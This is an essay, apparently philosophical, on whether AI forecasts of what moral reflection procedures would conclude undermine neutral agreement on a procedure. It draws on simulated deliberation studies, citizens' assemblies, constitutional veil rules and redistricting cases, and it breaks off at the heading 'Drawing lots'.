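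*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests a simulation against a 2017 South Korean poll, in which a panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built simulated citizens from respondents' survey records, had them read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and put them through three rounds of debate in 83 groups of six. The simulated citizens matched neither the panel's opening opinions nor its later changes. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to the panel than reasoning alone did.

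Simulated participants may stick too closely to the opinions they start with. In the simulated group experiments of *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), discussion seldom changed preferences substantially, and participants mostly used it to justify what they already thought, partly because each had a fixed persona. Detail about a person's past helps a model reproduce their present answers, but an instruction to stay in character may keep the model's answers from changing when the person would change their mind.

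The result of a deliberation may still be predictable by other means. According to the committee that ran the Korean poll, 36.6% of people at first favoured resuming construction, 27.6% favoured halting it, and 35.8% were undecided. If the undecided had split in the same proportion as the rest, 57% would have voted to resume. The actual figure was 59.5%. This is one case, chosen with hindsight, and the same method would fail wherever deliberation changed the balance between the two sides. But Group B in the opening example needed only a ten-point difference between P and Q to change its vote, and an ordinary opinion poll may sometimes detect a difference of that size.

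Better models and more deliberative polls to train them on will probably reduce many of these errors. Three other obstacles come more from the nature of reflection than from the current state of AI.

### Conclusions that depend on the order of arguments

People often grow attached to a view once they have settled on it, so the argument they hear first can influence them more than a better one they hear later. Suppose someone is undecided between two views, X and Y, about settling the stars. The best argument for X has a force of 4 and the best argument for Y has a force of 5, but the person gives an argument only half its weight if they already lean the other way. If they hear the argument for X first, they move 4 points towards X and then 2.5 points back, ending up 1.5 points in favour of X. If they hear the argument for Y first, they move 5 points towards Y and then 2 points back, ending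 up 3 points in favour of Y. A forecaster who knew everything about the person and the arguments except the order could not tell which view the person would end up favouring.

A forecaster who cannot tell what any one such person will conclude can still predict quite well how a large group of such people will divide. If a thousand of them each heard the arguments in their own random order, the share favouring X would almost certainly fall between 47% and 53%.

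Crowds stay unpredictable when people influence each other. In one model, known as a Pólya urn, an assembly begins with one speaker for X and one for Y, and each newcomer adopts the view of an earlier speaker picked at random. The share supporting X eventually settles, but before the assembly starts, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An early lead tends to last. If seven of the first ten speakers favour X, it has a 91% chance of ending up with a majority, and if 70 of the first 100 do, a majority is practically certain.

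A more capable forecaster might better predict who will speak first, whom people will listen to, and which arguments they will already have heard. But if a fair lottery set the speaking order after the forecast, no forecaster could do better than give the correct odds, at least until the process was under way. Procedure P draws its members by lot, but a large random sample closely resembles the population, so choosing them this way makes the outcome harder to predict only if a few early speakers can sway the rest.

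### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes seem impossible to predict faster than by carrying them out. One example starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 this takes 10 steps, from 27 it takes 111, and from 28 it takes 18. The obvious way to find the number of steps is to carry them out. Computer scientists have proved that, for any reasonable time limit, there are problems that a computer can solve within that limit but not in much less. Nobody has shown that moral reflection is this hard to predict, but a long argument in which each idea depends on the last might be.

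Even then, the conclusion may be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. In the halving and tripling game, every starting number anyone has tried ends at 1. Similarly, a forecaster who could not predict a single speech might see that almost any course the debate could take leads to Y.

Even without a shortcut, a forecast can take less time than the process it predicts. A computer that did everything an assembly does, but a thousand times faster, would finish ten years of deliberation in less than four days. Faster machines would make the lack of a shortcut matter less in practice, though the forecaster would still have to run the process to learn the result. Coherent extrapolated volition would be a forecast of this kind.

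The forecaster's copy of the participants must start in the right state, however, and small errors can grow. If the effect of an error doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of 2<sup>120</sup>, or about 10<sup>36</sup>, over ten years. Halving the initial error would extend the useful range of the forecast by only one month, so greater capability would help little. But nobody has measured how fast such errors grow in moral discussion, and they might shrink if good arguments tend to bring people to the same conclusion from different starting points.

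### Forecasts that change what they predict

People taking part in a reflection may hear the forecast, and their reactions might make it false. Some will take it as evidence that the predicted conclusion is right, since wiser versions of themselves are going to reach it. Others will resent having a machine predict what they are going to think.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, both from 1954, showed that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a published forecast. Let *f*(*x*) be the share of people who will support X if the published forecast is *x*. The forecast comes true if *f*(*x*) = *x*. The actual share cannot fall below a forecast of 0% or rise above a forecast of 100%. So if *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast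 never makes the result jump, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must be exactly right.

Suppose 60% of people would support X if nobody published a forecast, but support falls by half a point for every percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If the forecaster publishes 60%, support falls to 55%. If the forecaster allows for that drop and publishes 55% instead, support is 57.5%. The forecast that comes true is 56.7%, because it exceeds 50% by 6.7 points and so reduces support by about 3.3 points.

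Votes may not vary continuously with a forecast if people respond to which side is predicted to win rather than to the predicted margin. Suppose 40% of an assembly will always vote for X, 40% will always vote for Y, and the other 20% will vote against whichever side the forecaster names. The named side will then lose by 60% to 40%, so no public forecast of the winner can be right, however capable the forecaster is.

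Publishing a probability can restore continuity, but the accurate forecast may be useless. Suppose an assembly has a 90% chance of choosing X if it hears no forecast, and publishing a probability of *x* lowers this to 0.9 − 0.8*x*. The only forecast that is accurate once published is 50%, even though a forecaster who published nothing could be 90% sure of the result. With so little information about the outcome, voters might compare procedures on their merits after all.

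More than one forecast may also come true if published. If 20% of people always support X, 20% always support Y, and the other 60% join whichever side they expect to win, a published forecast of 80% for X will be right, and so will one of 20%. A more capable forecaster would be better at predicting how people will react and at finding both forecasts. But both would be accurate, so accuracy can't settle which to publish, and whoever chooses decides the result. Harford noted that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind computerised forecasts.

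## Does forecasting rule out neutral endorsement of a reflection procedure?

Suppose that AI overcomes these obstacles, so that people choosing a reflection procedure can read its conclusions before anyone runs it. The case against neutral endorsement then has five premises:

1. An AI system can forecast in detail what each available procedure would conclude.
2. The people choosing between the procedures have the forecasts and believe them.
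3. Different procedures would reach different conclusions.
4. The choosers disagree about which of those conclusions they want.
5. They rank procedures only by the conclusions they expect.

If all five hold, anyone who picks a procedure is picking a conclusion. In the formula for groups A, B and C, the two probabilities then differ by 100 percentage points, *s* is positive for some groups and negative for others, and every merit score is zero. Koray's theorem also assumes that voters care only about results.

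The table shows what still follows if one premise is false and the other four are true.

| False premise | What still follows |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are detailed | People vote for whichever procedure has the better odds of giving the answer they want |
| All the choosers have the forecasts | Those without one may endorse a procedure neutrally, but others can take advantage of them |
| Procedures reach different conclusions | Forecasts give nobody a reason to prefer one procedure to another |
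| The choosers disagree about the conclusions | Everyone backs the same procedure, but only for its conclusion |
| The choosers care only about conclusions | Forecasts influence people, but other reasons may outweigh them |

Without disagreement, people would still agree on a procedure, but they would no longer be neutral. More capable AI could make forecasts more detailed and more widely available. It would not by itself make procedures reach different conclusions or make people care only about those conclusions, so the argument rests mainly on those two premises.

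### Guarding a reflection and predicting it

Forecasts of moral reflection may stay imprecise for the reasons given in the previous section, such as the influence of who speaks first. But the AI that makes a long reflection safe might also be able to predict its outcome.

In an online discussion, one sceptic of the long reflection argued that any AI able to protect the reflection could compute much of the answer it would reach. The AI would have to block whatever might distort people's thinking, such as a catastrophe, without blocking whatever might improve it. To tell the two apart, the AI would have to understand how people's values develop, and that understanding would give it many shortcuts to the answer.

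The sceptic imagined someone complaining that it was unfair to have less influence just because they hated posting on Facebook. If the AI kept changing its rules to compensate such people, the people in the reflection would only be acting out an extrapolation that the AI was directing. If it never did, some undesirable social process might take over the future.

This argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. An AI could stop wars and bribery without knowing what people would decide in peace. But whether a speaker is enlightening an audience or manipulating it may depend on what the listeners would think of the speech after more reflection. To rule on such cases, the AI would need at least a partial forecast. So if AI provides the security that a long reflection needs before it starts, a fairly good forecaster may already exist when the reflection begins.

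Another participant replied that prediction need not take decisions away from people. The AI could simulate a civilisation the way an author writes a story without a plan, letting the characters' choices determine what happens. It could predict, with little computation, roughly what the simulated people would eventually decide and use those predictions to improve earlier stages of the simulation. The people would still make the decisions, and their later decisions would shape how the AI guided the earlier stages.

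Under this reply, people still reach the conclusion themselves, but they no longer start out ignorant of it. The reply also makes the early stages depend on a forecast of the later ones. If several endings are possible, and people in each would approve of the guidance that led there, then whoever chooses which forecast to act on first also influences the ending.

Moral concerns may also limit forecasts. Yudkowsky considered forbidding the AI to simulate people in such detail that the simulations became sentient. He thought this might make it less accurate about individuals, although it might still be able to predict the shared wishes of a whole population. The restriction could also introduce biases, for instance if the AI couldn't predict what people would conclude about which simulations are sentient.

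### Whether procedures would reach different conclusions

If every sound procedure led to the same conclusion, people would have to choose between the assembly and the panel on cost, speed and fairness. The same issue arises for a single person. Many philosophers hold that what is good for someone depends on what an idealised version of them would want, perhaps one with full information and no errors of reasoning. Critics doubt that each person has only one idealised version.

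One of their examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist hears about it and wonders whether their idealised self would have read it. The altruist considers the book brainwashing, but would consider it insightful after reading it. More information about the world doesn't settle which judgement is right, and the altruist can predict the book's effect without knowing whether to trust it.

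People might try to settle such cases by consulting their own views about how to reflect, but those views may conflict or vary with what they have recently read. Consulting their idealised selves is circular, because they must first decide how to idealise. It also doesn't help much if the person a procedure produces would approve of it, since successful brainwashing would leave its victims grateful, and each of the four voting rules in the example with 19 voters selected itself.

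Different idealisations may still agree on a great deal. Almost no plausible version of anyone would want to fill the universe with helium, so a forecast that P and Q would both reject this plan gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other. Yudkowsky thought that different starting designs for CEV might converge on one result or settle on several, each the best by its own standard. He could accept any of them as long as the world was a good place to live. A forecast gives people who share this attitude little reason to give up their neutrality, but groups A and B care which answer they get.

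Some philosophers have also considered what a person should do if their idealised selves disagree. A committed environmentalist's idealised selves might include a marine biologist, a green investment banker and an eco-terrorist, because each of these lives could satisfy desires the person already has. These selves could vote, perhaps by the Borda rule, but the actual person could hardly work out the result. A superhuman forecaster could tell them the result, but they still might not care about it.

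Some propose instead that the actual person survey the idealised selves and choose one to trust, as if appointing a trustee. The actual person may be ignorant and inconsistent, but every candidate has passed the tests of full information and sound reasoning, so they conclude that the choice is up to the person.

On this view, choosing a way of reflecting while knowing what it will conclude is a proper use of a person's freedom. This seems sensible in the environmentalist's case. Someone who foresaw that one way of reflecting would turn them into a terrorist would have a good reason to avoid it, and it would be reckless not to check where it led. The freedom is harder to justify for groups, because if A appoints a trustee who favours X, B has to live with the result too.

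### Rigging a procedure to fit an answer

Some critics suspect that philosophers choose idealisations to get the answers they already want. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replied to the philosopher David Enoch, who had made the fullest version of this charge. Enoch compared idealising a person to repairing a watch. Repairing a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be correct and repairing it would be pointless. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear why anyone should correct those desires first, except to avoid embarrassing results. Another critic, Arthur Ripstein, had argued that nobody can choose between idealisations without considering the answers they give.

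Sobel answered that full information would be a strange choice for anybody trying to rig the result, since a common complaint about full-information theories is that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. He also gave a reason for idealising that does not depend on the answer: people should understand what they are choosing. A careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream might cleanse the palate between flavours and vary their order. Researchers could run the test double-blind so that nobody, including its designer, could peek at the answer.

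A good forecaster would undermine Sobel's point that rigging is difficult, because designers could find out what each idealisation would lead a person to want. His reason for idealising would still hold. Cleansing the palate is a good idea even if the designer knows that the taster will choose vanilla. But good reasons usually leave some details open. If water and bread cleanse the palate equally well, and a forecast shows that water leads to vanilla and bread to chocolate, the designer can pick the winning flavour by choosing between them and still defend every feature of the test.

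Rigging gets easier as the number of defensible designs grows. Suppose each design has only a 10% chance, independently of the others, of reaching the conclusion a designer wants. The chance that at least one reaches it is 27% if the designer looks through three designs and 81% if the designer looks through sixteen. Yudkowsky thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to look through as many as sixteen.

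Ignoring forecasts also has a drawback, because someone who stays neutral by not finding out where a procedure leads is choosing with less information than they could have had. Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, explained what is desirable as what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. But an announcement that P will yield X falls far short of such a forecast, because B would not learn from it what living with X would be like.

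### When people would disagree about the conclusions

Groups A, B and C already disagree about settling the stars. But reflection may also reach conclusions on questions nobody has considered yet, and people with no opinion on a question have no reason to take sides. Other conclusions might shock everyone equally. All three groups would then agree to reject the procedure that led to them, but their agreement would not be neutral.

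Some conclusions might be impossible to judge in advance. In another of the critics' examples, a person meets an idealised self with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light but cannot explain why in terms the person understands. The person could instead choose a world of happy puppies, which is at least clearly pleasant. Even with an exact forecast of such a conclusion, A and B might not know whether it was what they wanted. They would have to decide how far to trust the procedure, much as they would without a forecast.

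The most dangerous disagreements would be about whose wishes count. Yudkowsky considered a case in which the extrapolated wishes of 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish and those of the other 20% did not. The 80% might vote to rewrite the process to include only themselves. He called this a real possibility but thought it dangerous to change the design to rule it out. He also saw little point in using CEV if programmers were going to tamper with it to make it come out "right".

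People may accept that risk while nobody knows who the 20% are. If a forecaster identified them, those people would have an overwhelming reason to oppose the whole project. CEV would then provoke the kind of fight that Yudkowsky hoped it would prevent.

### Reasons other than the conclusion

Many people also want to take part in reaching the conclusion. *Free to Optimize* warns that a stronger agent can help a weaker one so effectively that the good outcome no longer depends on the weaker one's choices. For that reason, someone might prefer ten years of deliberation in an assembly to an AI that would announce the same answer tomorrow. The conclusion is the same either way, so it cannot explain the preference.

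Yudkowsky thought that humanity should invent its own philosophies rather than ask its extrapolated volition for them. He even allowed that the AI might learn to predict people and then find that they did not want a machine to predict them. In that case, he expected the attempt at CEV to fail early and harmlessly.

The essay *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* argues that a decision belongs to the person who makes it, even if an AI can predict it better than they can. If an AI shows people a proof of what they will do, they can ignore it and do something else. People can also still want to take part in a decision when they know the likely result. Voters turn out in safe seats, and defendants facing overwhelming evidence still want a hearing.

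These values can outweigh a forecast. In the opening example, B preferred Q by nine points after the forecast. If its members also valued a place in the assembly at ten points, they would vote for P knowing it would yield X. Their vote would be better evidence of neutrality than the unanimous vote before the forecast, because they would now be giving up the answer they wanted.

Neutrality can be tested by imagining the opposite forecast. If the forecaster had announced that P would yield Y and Q would yield X, Group A would have switched to Q, so its support for P fails the test. Group B would pass if it valued the assembly enough to back P under either forecast.

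Fairness may also matter by ruling out some procedures. If B refuses to consider any procedure that excludes ordinary citizens, it cannot switch to the panel of philosophers, whatever the panel would conclude. But B could still use a forecast to choose between two assemblies that it thought equally fair.

It is unclear how common such commitments are. The experiments found little evidence of them, but people dividing a few euros had less reason to care about taking part than citizens debating humanity's future would.

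### Treating a forecast as evidence

Group B might also take the forecast as a sign that it is mistaken. If a careful and well-informed assembly would choose X, perhaps X is right.

Suppose again that P reaches the right answer 80% of the time and Q 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that B is 90% sure of Y. B then hears that P will yield X and Q will yield Y. Its confidence in Y should fall to 77%, because P is the more reliable procedure. B still thinks Y is more likely, so if it wants the right answer, it will back Q. But if B thought that P was right 95% of the time, its confidence in Y would fall to 42%, and it would back P. B would switch to P once it thought P was right more than about 93% of the time.

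Above that level, B's endorsement passes the test of the opposite forecast. B backs P now that the forecast is X, and would also have backed it if the forecast had been Y, because B trusts P's general reliability. Group A, which is just as sure of X, would reason the same way, so the two groups would agree on P neutrally even though both knew its conclusion.

This requires a lot of trust, and it is hard to see how P could earn it without an agreed list of right answers. The reasoning also assumes that A and B are trying to find the same right answer. If they want different things, B can learn from the forecast what an assembly would come to want, but not that B is wrong to want something else.

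Yudkowsky thought it silly and harmful to argue with a forecast of one's own wishes, but he felt no obligation to move his opinions towards a forecast of humanity's. If he disagreed with CEV, he might have missed good reasons. But the extrapolation might also be wrong, his own extrapolated wishes might differ from humanity's, or a different starting design might have given a different answer. He wanted to keep making his own decisions so that he could one day grow up and vote.

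People can refuse to follow even a procedure they consider ideal. Someone who learned that ideal reflection would make them cruel might treat this as a warning about themselves and decide to become a different sort of person. They would be making a choice about the conclusion, so seeing the forecast would end their neutral endorsement of the procedure.

### Partial forecasts

Forecasts of moral reflection will probably give odds, not certainty. In the opening example, the groups think P is one point better than Q on its merits. A forecast can change a group's vote only if the group's stake in the answer, multiplied by the difference in the odds, exceeds one point.

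| Group's stake in the answer | Difference in the odds that cancels P's advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | None, even with a certain forecast |
| 2 points | 50 percentage points |
| 10 points | 10 percentage points |
| 100 points | 1 percentage point |

Below these levels, the group backs P whichever way the forecast leans, so it remains neutral by the test of the opposite forecast. A rough forecast therefore does little harm when people have modest stakes. But people who believe that settling the stars would be a moral catastrophe may have stakes of hundreds of points, so even a very weak forecast can determine whether they back P. They are also the people whose agreement a reflection procedure most needs.

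A procedure that settles many questions is less vulnerable. Suppose a reflection covers 100 questions, and every group has ten points at stake in each. P is one point better than Q on each question, for a total advantage of 100 points. If a forecaster finds that the odds under P and Q differ by ten percentage points on every question, each difference is worth one point to a group. If these differences help or harm the group at random, their sum will usually be within 20 points of zero, so nearly every group will back P on its merits.

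Even exact forecasts would leave many groups neutral. Suppose P and Q would give opposite answers to all 100 questions, and each group is equally likely to prefer either answer to any given question. Then about 63% of groups would choose P even if the forecaster had reversed every prediction.

This protection disappears if the differences all favour the same side. For example, panels of philosophers might be consistently more cautious than assemblies of citizens. In the partial-forecast case, a cautious group would then gain one point from Q on every question, or 100 points in all, which would cancel P's entire advantage. The most important factor is therefore whether people can tell which side a procedure generally favours, and a forecaster may discover this long before it can predict the answer to any particular question.

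### Forecasts that only one side has

If only A has the forecast, B and C can still endorse P neutrally, but they may be agreeing to something A has arranged. Suppose everyone knows that exactly one of P and Q will yield X, and A secretly knows which. If it is P, A proposes it and points out, correctly, that P is fairer and more careful. B and C agree for those reasons, and P wins unanimously. If it is Q, A can look for a point in Q's favour, such as its low cost.

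B and C would be right to believe that their own endorsement is neutral, but mistaken to assume that the agreement as a whole was neutral. Each person's reasons for accepting a proposal may be independent of its conclusion even though someone else chose the proposal to secure that conclusion. Neutral endorsement by the voters is therefore not enough to make the result legitimate if whoever set the agenda knew what the result would be.

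Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers and their American counterpart take the same gamble as long as neither side has looked at the outcome. If the American had looked and the al-Qaeda programmers had not, their agreement would rest on a mistake that only he knew about.

A party with private forecasts might also influence the reflection after it begins. Some readers of *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* objected that anyone who can predict how people will respond, and can choose what they hear, can determine what they decide. One compared this to boiling a kettle, which doesn't require controlling each exchange of heat inside it. Group A could test different accurate briefing papers on its forecaster and supply the ones predicted to lead to X. The author replied that when manipulation is strong enough, the decision no longer belongs to the person. On that view,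 an assembly under A's influence would not really carry out the reflection that B and C had endorsed.

Even unfounded suspicion can end an agreement. Suppose B doesn't know whether A has a forecast. A would propose P on its merits if it had no forecast, but would otherwise propose whichever procedure yields X. If B thinks there is an 18% chance that A has a forecast, then hearing A propose P raises B's estimate of the probability that P will yield X from 50% to 55%, and lowers its estimate for Q to 45%. This ten-point difference is just enough to cancel P's advantage on the merits. If B is any more suspicious, it will vote for Q, even if A has no forecast and proposed P on its merits.

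## Ways to keep the choice of procedure neutral

If B would vote against the better procedure just because A might have a forecast, both groups have a reason to look for safeguards. Constitution-writers, courts and governments have devised several ways to stop people from choosing rules for their own advantage, though none of them had to deal with a superhuman forecaster.

In the formula for the three groups, the predicted result drops out if the chooser thinks both procedures are equally likely to yield X, or has no stake in the answer. Safeguards can therefore either hide the result or make it irrelevant to whoever is choosing. Better forecasts directly threaten only the safeguards that hide the result, because someone with no stake can read even the most exact forecast and still compare P and Q on their merits.

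### Veil rules for officials

Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, drew much the same distinction. A veil rule leaves officials unsure who will gain from their decisions. For example, a stock-market regulator who has to put their savings in a blind trust no longer knows which shares they own. A conflict-of-interest rule ensures that officials themselves won't gain, for example by barring judges from hearing cases in which they have money at stake. Buchanan and Tullock had looked for uncertainty among the people who write a constitution, while Vermeule looked for rules in the US constitution that impose it on the officials who govern under it.

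Two of these rules require criminal laws to be prospective and general. The constitution bans ex post facto laws, which punish acts committed before the law existed, and bills of attainder, which punish particular people without a trial. Vermeule used three imaginary laws to show why both bans are necessary. The first imposes the death penalty on everyone who steals from now on. The second imposes it on everyone who has stolen in the past, so legislators can pass it safely once they have checked that they and their friends never stole. The third imposes it on anyone named Vermeule who steals from now on, and everybody knows whom it threatens.

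The ban on retroactive punishment creates a veil because predicting who will break a law is harder than finding out who already has. A forecaster who could list future thieves would remove that difference, and legislators could check the list for their friends before voting for a law against theft. Generality has the same weakness because, as Brennan and Buchanan argued, it works by making a rule's effects hard to calculate.

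Making rules durable, which Brennan and Buchanan also recommended, is supposed to have a similar effect. Vermeule doubted that it works, because people care less about the distant future. Suppose a rule gives its author ten points this year and takes away one point every year after that, forever. If the author values each year 10% less than the one before, the future losses are worth only nine points to the author now, so the author adopts the rule.

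Delaying when a decision takes effect removes the immediate gain from it. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next election of representatives. Members who might lose their seats therefore cannot tell whether they are voting a pay rise for themselves or for the rivals who replace them. But this relies on members already being uncertain about who will win. If a forecaster told them who would be re-elected, the certain winners could vote themselves a rise much as if there were no delay.

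Vermeule also considered randomisation, such as choosing a law's effective date by lot. The US constitution contains no open lottery, although ordinary law uses lotteries to pick jury pools and panels of judges. Vermeule suggested that the framers may have been uncomfortable leaving to chance decisions they thought should be based on reason.

Veil rules have two drawbacks. The first is that they lose information. If every law took effect ten years after its passage, legislators would be far more impartial, but the laws in force would always have been written without knowledge of the past decade. The second is that they reduce what the framers called energy. The framers thought self-interest was people's main motive for acting, so officials who could not see what they stood to gain would do less. Vermeule used this to explain why most of the constitution's veil rules bind Congress and hardly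 any bind the president. The framers feared an overactive legislature and wanted a vigorous executive, even if that meant some self-serving decisions. A reflection procedure might likewise struggle to find sponsors if nobody were assured of getting the answer they wanted.

### Choosers with nothing to gain

British Columbia tried to keep self-interest out of a choice of electoral system. Its Liberal Party had lost the 1996 election despite winning the most votes. Before the 2001 election, the party promised to let randomly selected citizens review the system. It did not yet know that plurality voting would give it 77 of the 79 seats.

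The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) describes how the assembly's members were chosen. Organisers sent 23,034 letters, and about 7% of the recipients said they were interested. The organisers drew one man and one woman for each district from those who came to local meetings. They then drew two Aboriginal members, because the first draw had produced none. With the chair, the assembly had 161 members. It excluded anyone directly involved in politics, as French (2012) notes in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, a review of two books.

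The members spent most of 2004 attending lectures, holding public hearings and comparing systems. In October they chose the single transferable vote over a German-style mixed system, 123 votes to 31. Under this system, voters rank the candidates in districts with several seats, and votes that a candidate does not need or cannot use pass to the voter's next choice. The members then voted 146 to 7 to recommend the system to the province.

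The members knew the likely results. Their terms of reference required them to consider how a new system would affect the parties and the government, and they predicted in their report that minority and coalition governments would become normal. A party leader would have used that prediction to work out how many seats the party would win or lose. The members had no seats at stake, although many presumably had a favourite party, so a more accurate forecast would have given them little new reason to favour one system.

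However, somebody else could have used a forecaster to steer the members, most of whom began with almost no knowledge of electoral systems. According to French, a team led by Patrick Fournier found no bias in how the staff presented the options, but thought it hard to believe that the teachers had no influence at all. An organiser with a good enough forecaster could predict which of several honest and competent lecturers would leave students favouring a particular system, and hire that one.

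People with a stake also decided what would happen to the recommendation. In the 2005 referendum, 57.69% of voters supported it, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, according to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005). The law required 60%, so the proposal failed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% of voters supported it. Ontario's citizens' assembly also voted to replace plurality, and 37% of the province's voters agreed in 2007. French reports that Fournier's team proposed keeping such assemblies together after their final vote to campaign for their recommendations. The recommendations would then get some of the vigorous campaigning that a party provides when it expects to gain seats.

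Induced preference can also affect the decision to appoint an assembly. Pilet, Bol and colleagues surveyed 14,043 people in 15 Western European countries for *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (2023). They asked whether randomly selected citizens should make decisions instead of politicians, and told some respondents how popular certain policies were in their country. Support for the assemblies depended partly on whether respondents expected a result they would like, and an opinion poll gave them a rough forecast of what an assembly would conclude.

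In November 2025 a committee of the provincial legislature asked the government to consider another assembly. *Toward a Stronger Democracy in BC* (Special Committee on Democratic and Electoral Reform, 2025) records that some opponents had told the committee that academic advisers could sway such a body. In December, Premier David Eby, whose party had won a narrow majority under plurality in 2024, rejected the idea, according to *Premier Eby rejects further discussion on proportional representation* (Assalaarachchi, 2026). A historian quoted there thought there was little political appetite for a fourth attempt after three referendums. Eby also had grounds to predict what an assembly would recommend, which nobody had in 2003, because both of Canada's provincial assemblies had recommended abandoning plurality. Whether or not this influenced him, a politician who wants to keep plurality now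 has good reason not to appoint a third assembly.

Several US states no longer let their legislatures draw district maps, for similar reasons. California's independent commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party. State auditors screen the applicants, legislative leaders may strike some names, and a lottery picks the first eight members, who choose the other six. Members cannot hold elected office in the state for ten years, so none of them can draw a district and then soon run in it.

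That ban removes a personal stake but leaves a partisan one. To limit the partisan stake's influence, the commission requires at least three votes from each of its three groups to adopt a map. Members can use past results to estimate how each proposed district would vote, and each side can block a map it thinks is unfair to it. A better forecaster would make such unfairness easier to detect. But mutual vetoes produce compromise rather than neutrality, and they can end in deadlock. The commission also depends on continued public support, and in 2025 California's voters set aside its congressional map in response to Texas's redistricting.

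A ban on holding office can remove choosers' stake in a salary or a seat, but no rule can make people indifferent to a moral question such as what humanity should value. Organisers could instead look for people who have no opinion on settling the stars. But some of them would form an opinion when they heard the forecast, and the rest might not care enough to choose carefully. This approach would also exclude the people who had already thought hard about the question.

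### Choosing before good forecasts exist

After the disputed US presidential election of 1876, Congress had to decide how to count the contested votes, and everyone knew which candidate each choice would help. It created a commission of fifteen members. Both parties expected the deciding member to be David Davis, a Supreme Court justice with a reputation for independence, but Davis left for the Senate and a Republican took his place. The commission then voted eight to seven to award every disputed electoral vote to the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes.

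Congress tried to write a permanent rule a decade later, in the bill that became the Electoral Count Act of 1887. Vermeule quotes Senator John Sherman, who recommended the bill in 1886 because a new administration had recently begun and "no party advantage can be derived from our decision".

Choosing a procedure early requires forecasts to be weak only at the time of the choice. If people pick P when nobody can tell where it leads, an accurate forecast twenty years later doesn't make their original reasons less neutral. But it can give the people it shows will lose a reason to abandon P, a problem that also threatens early deals.

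People who cannot repeal a rule may reinterpret it. Vermeule pointed out that officials who know how an old rule affects them will exploit any ambiguity in it. After the 2020 election, Donald Trump's supporters argued that the vice-president could refuse to count some states' votes, partly because the 1887 act was badly drafted. Congress rewrote the act in December 2022, nearly two years before the next presidential election. A reflection procedure might have to survive decades of such attempts at reinterpretation, and a good forecaster would tell each side which reading of the rules to press for.

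There may also be less time left to choose a procedure neutrally than it seems. AI still predicts the results of deliberation poorly, but people with very high stakes may already find enough of a hint in a current opinion poll to decide how to vote on the procedure.

Choosing early also means knowing less about how well the procedures work. Nobody has run a ten-year assembly, and trials might show that Q corrects factual mistakes far more often than P. The three groups could instead commit early to a test, agreeing now to adopt whichever of P and Q does better in trials on unrelated questions, on measures fixed in advance. They would then learn how well the procedures work without having to vote again after the forecast. The measures would have to be precise, or each group would later argue for the interpretation that suited it.

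### Agreeing not to look

People can also agree not to look at information that would help them predict the outcome. Orchestras audition players behind a screen, and many teachers mark exams without seeing the students' names. In Iowa, the legislative staff who draw district maps are not allowed to use past election results, voters' party registrations or incumbents' addresses.

It is difficult to make sure that decision-makers don't look at information they have agreed not to use. In 2021 North Carolina's redistricting committees adopted criteria that barred the use of racial and election data, and the House drew its official map on a public terminal. Destin Hall, the House committee's chairman, later acknowledged under oath that he had also looked at "concept maps", the Associated Press reported in *NC redistricting trial concludes; ruling coming within days*. Hall and a legislative attorney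 had produced them in private strategy sessions, according to Eastern NC Now's *Destin Hall’s “Concept Maps”*. The concept maps no longer existed by the time opponents sued, so the plaintiffs asked the court to presume that the maps would have revealed the use of racial and political data.

Withholding information may not keep people ignorant even if everyone obeys the rule. In a later case, North Carolina Republicans said that racial data had not been in the computer when they redrew the districts. Carolina Public Press reported that three federal judges found this credible but also observed that race and politics are almost impossible to separate in the state's voting patterns. A mapmaker who knows how a neighbourhood votes can make a good guess about its racial makeup. Similarly, a chooser who declines to read a forecast for P and Q may still know the latest polls and which campaigners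 support each procedure. The better an AI system is at drawing inferences, the more information people would have to give up to stay ignorant.

A private query to an AI system might leave even less evidence than a discarded map. In the earlier example, B stopped supporting P if it thought there was slightly more than an 18% chance that A had a forecast. Suppose twenty organisations sympathetic to A could each run a forecast, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in secret and passing the result to A. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18.2%, which is just enough to lose B's vote. Developers could program their systems to refuse such queries and let inspectors examine their records, but this would reassure B only if nobody outside the agreement had a comparable system.

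So this device can work even with a good forecaster, but only if the parties can verify each other's restraint. If they cannot, publishing the forecast may be better. That would probably end their neutrality, but it would stop one side from exploiting the other's ignorance.

Refusing all forecasts also means ignoring warnings. One compromise, modeled on Yudkowsky's Last Judge, is to have one trusted person read the forecasts for P and Q and veto a procedure only if it would end in disaster, meaning an outcome that all three groups reject. If there is no veto, the groups learn only that, and they choose between P and Q on the merits. They would have to trust the reader to keep silent about X and Y, and the reader might be tempted to stretch the definition of a disaster.

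### Drawing lots

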